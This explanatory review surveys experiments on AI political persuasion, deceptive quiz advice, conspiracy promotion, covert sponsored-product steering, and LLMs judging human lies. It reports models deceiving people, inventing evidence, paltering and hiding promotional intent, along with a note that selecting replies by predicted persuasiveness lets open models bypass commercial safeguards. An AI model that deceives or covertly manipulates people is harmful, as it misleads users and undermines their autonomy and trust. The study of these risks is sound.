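The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. They involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

| Change | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
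| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Giving the model personal details | 0.4 pp |

A model's persuasiveness depended less on its size than on what developers did after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in the later training OpenAI gave them, but the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 percentage point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

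The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the paper's preprint, a small Llama model's effect was about 6 percentage points without this step and 9 with it, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could do the same to an open model and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, by contrast, produced no clear gain.

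Models moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points when told to use facts and evidence, the most effective of the eight prompts, and by 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to imitate deep canvassing, a technique built on long, sympathetic conversation, worked less well than the simple instruction, though human canvassers may be better at it than models are.

With the facts prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, this is better evidence that information matters than a comparison between debaters and models, which differ in many ways. The prompt may still have changed more than the number of claims. Across all the conditions in these experiments, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 89% in the later contest with humans.

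Newer models may make even more factual claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.0 claims per message from a newer model given the same persuasion prompt, compared with an average of 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The comparison was not controlled, so the newer model is the most likely explanation for the difference but not a certain one.

Personal details made the model surprisingly little more persuasive. The researchers tried telling the model what the person thought and why, training it on personal data, and using those data to choose its replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point.

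A well-known earlier experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a much larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

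Personalization may not explain the difference between 81% and 22%. The original paper attributed the difference to personalization because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) now estimate that the odds are 49% higher with personal details than without, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the benefit could be large, small or nonexistent.

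The two sets of experiments therefore don't really conflict, and the larger one gives the more precise answer. GPT-4 may also have had more to gain from personal details in the debates, because Salvi and colleagues limited it to one or two sentences per stage. The choice of argument matters more when the model has room for only one. In a longer conversation, a model can make several arguments, and people usually tell it what they care about anyway.

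Other results on tailoring are mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse, so tailoring can backfire if the data about the recipient are wrong.

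### More persuasive and less accurate

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls it good news that information matters so much. Models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and no known wording works on everybody, which is reassuring as long as the evidence is true.

Most of the claims that models made in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were accurate. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Telling the newer version to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate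 claims from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, which would raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to nearly seven.

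The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims than the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

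The trade-off may also be avoidable. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. But Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, discussing the election experiments, warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to stay truthful, because their knowledge varies by subject (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

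People being persuaded are unlikely to catch the errors. In the contests with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

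When only accurate claims were counted, the R² between the number of claims and persuasiveness fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that claims persuade whether or not they are true. The comparison again uses 13 averages and would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with persuadees' failure to notice false claims. If audiences can't filter out errors, accuracy depends mainly on whoever builds and instructs the model. Some of the models in these contests were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

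### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. In the study, models asked 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The participants could then sign a real petition, which required their name and email address.

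The second of two experiments compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and where they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

Across strategies and models, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing. The experiments could easily have missed a modest relationship, because one had only 15 conditions and the other eight, and the eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. Still, the two experiments agreed, and in both, participants' reports of how much they had learned were closely related to changes in attitude but not to signing.

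A likely reason is that the two outcomes depend on different people. The models changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, and gained signatures mostly among people who already did. Another statistic can help persuade someone unconvinced, but someone who already agrees may only need to be asked and given an easy way to sign.

Claim density therefore explains the models' lead on policy issues better than it explains Claude's success at raising money. In the donation experiment, the people being persuaded rated Claude furthest ahead of the canvassers on helping them form a concrete plan to give, and less far ahead on explaining what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a slowed-down model in that experiment, so it is unknown whether human limits would have removed Claude's lead there too.

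## Persuading people of things that are false

The contests with debaters and canvassers were about policy stances, which have no agreed right answer, so they couldn't measure how well a model persuades people of something false. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with right answers in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 Americans online and made some of them quiz takers and the others persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a typed chat with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

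### A quiz with honest and dishonest advice

Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, as in whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts about the following two weeks, such as whether New York would get warmer.

Persuaders were randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right or wrong answer, so quiz takers got honest and dishonest advice from the same partner. The persuaders could see the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. Each chat lasted two to three minutes.

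The researchers paid participants £5 each and gave the most persuasive humans and the most accurate quiz takers another £10. They told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". They also banned web searches.

| Partner and goal | Quiz takers who chose the answer the partner wanted | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
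| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

(The two percentages in a row don't match exactly because the researchers scored compliance on forecasts against the recent trend, and accuracy against what later happened.)

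Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both honest and dishonest persuasion. Compliance rates overstate the success of dishonest persuasion, because people working alone already got 30% of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, and Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did. Its lead in honest persuasion was only 3.5 points, and that lead was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers left out 12 very easy questions.

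Quiz takers with a partner also became more confident. Averaged over honest and dishonest advice, those who talked with Claude got about 69% of the questions right, roughly the same as people working alone. But their average confidence was 79%, compared with 67% for people working alone.

The sample conversations give some idea of how the human persuaders compared with Claude. One human persuader claimed that Darwin's ship was called the Terrier, after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. Claude said that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and explained the supposed mix-up by pointing out that Darwin wrote about beagles. When another quiz taker asked which documents showed that Luther was the reformer's first name, Claude cited the registry of a monastery in Erfurt.

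The human persuaders were ordinary online participants who could win a bonus, so the quiz isn't evidence that Claude deceives better than a professional con artist. Schoenegger and colleagues correctly conclude that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from misleading people, but their instructions described a role-playing game with a consenting partner in which lying was "part of the fun". Claude might have responded differently to someone who openly wanted to cheat a stranger.

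### A second model, and an advantage that shrank

A revised version of the paper adds an experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaces the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. It beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

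The comparison between DeepSeek and humans is weaker than the one between Claude and humans, because the DeepSeek experiment had no human persuaders and Schoenegger and colleagues used those from the first experiment. On the trivia and invented-answer questions, which both experiments included, DeepSeek got people to choose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, against 40.0% for Claude and 28.2% for human persuaders. When the goal was the right answer, all three succeeded about 90% of the time or more, which left DeepSeek little room to do better than the human persuaders. The fact that it beat them only at dishonest persuasion is therefore poor evidence that it is especially good at deception.

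Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave a lead of around four points by the tenth. The humans' persuasiveness did not change over the quiz. Quiz takers kept following Claude's honest advice but became less willing to follow its dishonest advice. Those who had already resisted a false argument from Claude were especially likely to resist another.

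A likely explanation is that people who caught Claude in one lie trusted it less afterward. Nobody told them the right answers until the end, so they could only catch it on subjects they knew something about. Repetitive phrasing might also have put them off. Knowing that they were talking to a machine probably mattered less. About half the people with a human partner thought their partner was an AI, and they were no more resistant than the other half, though the comparison was too small to rule out a difference.

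### Confident wording

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain. They counted "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely", and hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably". The models used more maximizers than people did, and people used about 40% more hedges than the models. In an exploratory analysis, the frequency of maximizers accounted for part of Claude's lead. Message length also seemed to matter, but not when the researchers analyzed it together with maximizers.

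This idea is reasonable, since people tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. But the measure was crude, because the list of maximizers had only eight words and left out "definitely", which the paper gives as an example and which appears repeatedly in Claude's sample messages.

In the later contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, so confident wording did not explain the models' lead. The two results could both be right, because a confident tone might matter more in short messages, which have little room for evidence. Claude's messages in the quiz averaged 29 words, a tenth of the length of the models' messages in the policy debates. No experiment has tested this by giving a model the same arguments in confident and hesitant versions.

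### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In the experiment mentioned earlier, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. This is the best-known evidence that models can correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that the conversations worked even on people with deeply held beliefs, and that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also declined. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

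*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper because the researchers had not applied their rules for excluding participants consistently. A reanalysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a correction to their public data in September 2026. Its main analyses cover 2,044 people and still show the 20% reduction, which persists after two months.

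The 2024 experiment only had a model argue against conspiracy theories, so it doesn't show that truth wins when someone explains it patiently. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that also tested arguments for conspiracy theories. People named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true on a 100-point scale. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued either for the theory or against it.

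Choosing uncertain people made the comparison fair, because their belief could shift roughly as far in either direction. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. In all but one experiment, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
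|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard version argued for a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. People who heard arguments for a theory also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard arguments against it did, possibly because they liked having their suspicions confirmed.

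With the same permission to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it. Belief in it fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. A developer can evidently build a capable model that mostly refuses this task, but the other three companies' models in the same experiment complied.

### Whether truth has an advantage

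The results of the quiz and the conspiracy experiments seem to conflict on whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth. In the quiz, people working alone got 70% of the questions right, so honest advice could raise scores by at most 30 percentage points, while dishonest advice could lower them by as many as 70. Relative to those limits, the truth was easier to argue for. Claude's honest advice eliminated about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, and its dishonest advice made people get wrong about 22% of the questions they would otherwise have gotten right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%.

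In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o raised and lowered people's belief in conspiracies by about the same amount. The choice of participants may explain why this differs from the quiz results. Many quiz takers already knew that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, and a false argument had to overcome that knowledge. Costello and colleagues selected people with no firm view. The advantage of true arguments may therefore depend largely on what listeners already know, and it may be smallest on obscure or new subjects, where people most need protection from false ones.

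Truth did have some advantages even among the undecided. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by about nine points with Claude and with Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody had to publish anything.

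These comparisons concern whether a conclusion is true, but someone can argue for a false conclusion using only true claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is known as paltering.

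Fact-checking single claims would miss much of this. Lying more also probably doesn't make a model more convincing. When promoting conspiracy theories, Gemini had more than twice Claude's share of false claims, yet it persuaded people less. With only three models, this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the number of claims predicts persuasion whether or not they are accurate.

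The instruction to be truthful mainly helps a company that wants its chatbot to behave well, because someone who sets out to mislead people will leave it out.

### Steering shoppers without lying

Sellers rarely need to lie outright. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, while others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

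| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, unlabeled, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

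The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were given a zero. Most people scored zero, and even when the model promoted books openly, only 22% of participants reported any bias, though those who did could usually tell which books it had favored.

A chat window alone made little difference, so the effect came from instructing the model to promote certain books. Labels didn't clearly reduce the effect. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive but made its promotion harder to detect. Even then, the model got far more people to choose a sponsored book than placement alone did.

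Completely false claims were rare. The models praised the sponsored books, matched them to the reader's stated tastes and described them at greater length. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model had played down the alternatives, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the model used. A customer could check every statement and still not realize that the model was promoting books for a sponsor.

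Salvi and colleagues argue that the models really convinced people, because when everyone was offered a dollar in place of their chosen book, those whom a model had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. But roughly two-thirds of participants in every group took the dollar, although books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. Most of them probably didn't care much which book they had picked, which would have made them easy to steer. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so following the model's advice didn't leave people with a worse book on average. A seller pushing bad products might meet more resistance. The experiment had no human salesperson, so it doesn't show whether a good bookseller would have done as well.

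### Real losses, suspicion and time to check

Being deceived in these experiments cost participants little or no money. Quiz takers who believed a lie reduced their chance of a £10 bonus, which only about one in 14 of those with a partner received. Participants in the conspiracy experiments lost no money by being wrong. People may think harder when their savings are at risk, or less clearly if a fraudster frightens or rushes them. Scam trials come closer to those conditions.

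The participants had some reason to be suspicious. The quiz instructions warned that advice might be unhelpful, the consent form in the conspiracy experiments said information might be inaccurate, and some shoppers saw labels. The models succeeded anyway, so a general warning seems to offer little protection. Catching a specific lie may protect people better, judging by Claude's loss of influence during the quiz. Someone who trusts a chatbot and hears nothing they know to be false would have neither protection.

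Having time to check claims could matter more. A quick search would have shown which ship Darwin sailed on, but quiz takers had at most three minutes and weren't allowed to look it up. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated their belief again immediately after a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes.

Corrections worked very well in that experiment. After the unrestricted GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. Outside an experiment, though, people who have been misled rarely get an immediate rebuttal from someone who has read the whole conversation.

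The corrections were ethically necessary, but they prevented the researchers from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The quiz had no follow-up either. In the 2024 experiment, beliefs that a model had corrected stayed weaker for two months, but it is unknown whether false beliefs created by a model would last as long.

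## Language models as judges of who is lying

People in the quiz and conspiracy experiments often failed to notice that a model was misleading them. Models might be good at detecting human lies because, unlike people, they don't get tired and have no social reason to avoid making an accusation. The most direct evidence comes from experiments by the communication researcher David Markowitz and colleagues, who give a statement to general-purpose models with no special training in lie detection and ask whether the speaker is lying.

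### From believing nearly everyone to accusing nearly everyone

The first models in the series were more likely than people to call a statement true. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on the prompt, and their accuracy was 50% to 53%. The models called 67% to 99% true.

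OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had the most extreme bias in that study. Given a neutral question, it classified 99.4% of statements as true and detected about 1% of the lies (scores listed in Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025, *Reasoning Isn't Enough*). When the researchers included the share of lies in the prompt, it classified only 67% of statements as true, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Changing the prompt could therefore remove part of the bias.

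A later model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had the opposite problem. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had it judge video or audio recordings of people in 12 experiments. They ran the model more than 19,000 times, counting each run as one simulated participant. In one experiment, the people in the recordings were asked whether they had cheated in a game. The model recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, an article from Michigan State University.

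The model labeled 85.8% of the liars and 80.5% of the honest people as lying. If half the speakers are lying, its accuracy is (85.8 + 19.5) / 2 = 52.7%, close to the human average of 54%. If only one in ten is lying, its accuracy falls to 0.1 × 85.8 + 0.9 × 19.5 = 26.1%. Out of 1,000 such speakers, the model would correctly flag 86 of the 100 liars and wrongly flag about 725 of the 900 honest people. Only 10.6% of the people it flagged would be lying, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging people at random.

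When people talked about their friends, the same model called 71.7% of their statements true and was 57.7% accurate, its best result in the series. Its judgments seem to have depended more on the situation than on the speaker, since a person denying that they cheated sounds more like a suspect than a person describing a friend.

The model did worse on longer interviews about cheating, which averaged a little over two minutes. People judge these recordings with more than 70% accuracy. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the model's accuracy was 42.7%, which is worse than guessing. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers made lies as rare as they are in ordinary life. This drop was mostly because the model accused nearly everyone, and a judge who does that is right about as often as people lie. The paper's preprint calls this tendency a "strong guilt bias".

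Markowitz and Levine also told the model to act as various characters, including an FBI agent and an undergraduate, but this made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias. This isn't surprising, since Bond and DePaulo found that police officers and other professionals are no better than anyone else at judging lies.

All 12 experiments used the same small, fast model from 2024, so they can't show how a stronger model would have judged the same recordings.

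### Giving models theories of lying

In the next experiment, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether research on deception would help GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash detect lies. They chose seven theories and wrote a prompt for each that set out its core principles. In half the runs, software also searched the main publications on the theory and added the six most relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Each model judged 700 written statements and transcripts under every theory, with and without the added passages, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

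Accuracy was 54.5% when the prompts included passages from the literature and 54.6% when they didn't. The prompts without passages still summarized the theory, so this comparison shows that the passages added nothing to a summary, but not how the models would have done with no theory at all.

| Theory | What points to a lie or a truth | Statements called true | Truths recognized | Lies caught | Average of the last two |
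|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and less tidy | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | Honest people offer details that someone could check | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions slip out | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | Lying shows in arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 52% |
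| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars omit, evade and obscure | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 49% |

The choice of theory mostly changed how suspicious the models were. They called 32% of statements true under the verifiability approach and 88% under truth-default theory. Levine developed truth-default theory but took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

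The last column shows roughly how each theory would do if half the speakers were lying. The ranking differs from the one based on the paper's overall accuracy, where truth-default theory came second with 57.9%. That score is largely due to the high share of true statements, 416 out of 700. A judge who called every statement true would have scored 59.4%, higher than any of the seven theories.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when most of the people being judged are honest, as 94 of the 112 students were in one set of the cheating interviews. The models were right 29% of the time when given passages from interpersonal deception theory and 74% of the time when given passages from truth-default theory. But when accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies are averaged, the scores are 46% and 50%, no better than guessing. Neither theory helped the models tell liars from honest students, and truth-default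 theory raised overall accuracy only because it led them to accuse fewer people.

The two theories at the top of the table seem to have helped a little, mainly with hotel reviews. Half of these were genuine reviews from travel sites, and paid writers invented the other half. Using either theory, the models judged 66% to 72% of the reviews correctly, perhaps because someone inventing a stay has fewer concrete details to offer. Using the same theories, they judged 51% to 53% of statements about friends correctly.

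Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge a statement true. Most of the statements were true, so this tendency alone would have raised its accuracy, and it may not have been any better at spotting lies.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, which might keep them from believing whatever they read. Barkett and colleagues tested this with 200 of the hotel reviews, half of them fake. They compared three pairs of models, each pair from a single company, using three different prompts.

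| Company | Model without reasoning: reviews called true | Reasoning model: reviews called true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 90.8% | o3: 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55.3% | R1: 78.7% |

On average, the reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true and the ordinary models called 71% true. But DeepSeek's reasoning model called far more reviews true than its ordinary one did, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so even where the bias shrank, it's hard to attribute the change to reasoning. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people. The evidence for that is weak, since 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

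o3's accuracy was the most impressive result in the experiment. With a prompt that raised the possibility of deception, o3 recognized 74% of the genuine reviews and 75% of the fakes. A bias toward one answer could explain Gemini's high score on lies, but it can't explain o3's high scores on both kinds of review. With the other two prompts, o3's accuracy was 67%, still well above chance.

This performance may not carry over to judging whether a suspect or a job applicant is lying, for two reasons. The genuine and fake reviews came from different groups of people writing for different purposes, so a model could tell them apart by style without detecting any general sign of lying. The reviews have also been public since 2011, so o3's training data may have included them, possibly with labels showing which were fake.

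### High scores on courtroom testimony

Models have done better still on testimony from real trials. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of 121 courtroom video clips, and in the best configuration the model was 79.6% accurate. The prompt included other clips from the collection, labeled as truthful or deceptive. GPT-4o scored only 55.7% on statements about friends, even though it had labeled examples there too.

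The courtroom labels are doubtful because they come from trial outcomes. A guilty verdict counted as a sign that the speaker had lied, and an acquittal or exoneration as a sign that the speaker had told the truth. Some verdicts are wrong, and a guilty defendant can say many true things in a short clip. Jurors also decide partly on whether they believe the speaker, so a model that agrees with the verdict may be predicting whom jurors distrust.

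The transcripts may also reveal the outcome. Someone who describes the years they spent in prison for a crime they didn't commit has probably been exonerated, and a model could use that clue without judging honesty. The labeled examples could have helped in a similar way if some came from the same trial as the clip being judged. Markowitz and Levine's 2026 experiment used the same transcripts without labeled examples, and accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the theory and on whether the prompt included passages.

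Miah and colleagues found that models asked to justify their verdicts did not perform reliably better than models asked only for a verdict.

Letting models see the speaker didn't help either. Two open models that judged the courtroom clips from video alone were right 51% and 52% of the time, and both were right about 50% of the time on the videos about friends. These were fairly weak models, but Gemini also did badly with recordings. So missing faces and voices probably aren't the main reason models struggle with transcripts.

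### Evidence and skilled questions

A more serious objection is that these tests, like the studies of human judges, provide only a finished statement, so the judge cannot use the methods that usually expose lies. *Active Deception Detection* (Levine, 2014) describes three of these methods: checking what someone says against facts, asking questions that draw out signs of deception, and encouraging the person to admit the truth.

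Questions can help because liars and honest people want different things from an interview. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* explains that liars have something to hide, so they leave out incriminating facts and keep their stories simple. Honest people worry that the interviewer won't learn or believe what they know.

An interviewer can exploit this difference by holding back evidence. Suppose the police have a receipt that places a suspect in a shop on Tuesday afternoon, and they ask about that afternoon without mentioning the receipt. An innocent suspect will probably bring up the shop, while a guilty one may leave it out or deny having been there, and the receipt then contradicts the story. Someone who read both accounts without knowing about the receipt might find them equally believable.

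*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the most striking result for this approach. As Jarrett (2014) describes it in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, 33 students took a difficult quiz in pairs, with cash prizes for correct answers. An expert then interviewed them and judged every one correctly.

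The study tested one expert and one kind of lie, which is a narrow basis for a claim about experts, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. They got a more informative result when they showed the tapes to 136 other students, who had no special skill and asked no questions. Those students were right 79.1% of the time. Good questions apparently make lies easier to spot, even for people who only watch. Other interviews by experts have been less revealing, and Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) gives 77% as the upper end of what skilled questioning can achieve.

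Students judged the interviews fairly well, which makes the models' failures harder to attribute to a lack of evidence. Gemini did worse than guessing, even though it had access to the same information. Cohen reports that background information about the situation sometimes made the model more likely to judge that someone was lying and sometimes less likely, but rarely made it more accurate.

The four models in the 2026 experiment also read 67 full interview transcripts from the research by Levine, Clare and colleagues, including the interviewer's questions. Only five of the students were lying, too few to measure how well the models caught lies. The models called between 27% and 68% of the 62 honest students liars, depending on the theory and whether passages were included.

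The objection is therefore right about statements without context, but poor questioning can't explain all of the results. Missing evidence might explain more. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that signs in a person's words or behavior reveal much about whether a particular statement is true. If Levine is right, a model needs something to compare a story with, such as a receipt or another witness, and the models in these experiments rarely had that.

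### Models that ask the questions

A model could also conduct the interview. In *PICon* (2026), a model interrogates other models that play invented people. It is prompted to ask for details it can check or compare. If the character claims to have a job, the interrogator asks for the company, then the job title, the manager's name, the office and the route to work. It looks for contradictions and claims about things that don't exist.

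These tactics are sensible, but the interrogator is instructed to assume that the subject's identity is made up. That assumption is fine for finding flaws in invented characters, but with a real person it would encourage the same bias that led Gemini to accuse four out of five honest speakers of lying.

*PRISON* (2025) stages police interviews in which models play both the officer and the suspects. In one scene, the officer notices that a suspect named Jack is steering his companion's answers, tells him to be quiet, and asks the companion to name the café they supposedly visited. A good detective would also separate witnesses and press for specifics. But the liars were also models, and people may give themselves away differently.

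### Deception games

Games offer a cleaner test, because the rules assign each player a role and the researchers know who has to lie. An early example, *To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023), used conversations from a television game show. The researchers built a detector on a language model and trained it to pick out telling cues in the language. The detector had only the words, but it did about as well as the human participants, who could also see and hear the speakers. Because it was specially trained, the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would have matched the human participants.

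Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, asked a general-purpose model, GPT-4 Turbo, to identify the mafia players from transcripts of the game Mafia. In this game, a few players secretly work together and have to deceive the rest through conversation. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate on 35 games that GPT-4o played against copies of itself than on 28 games played by people.

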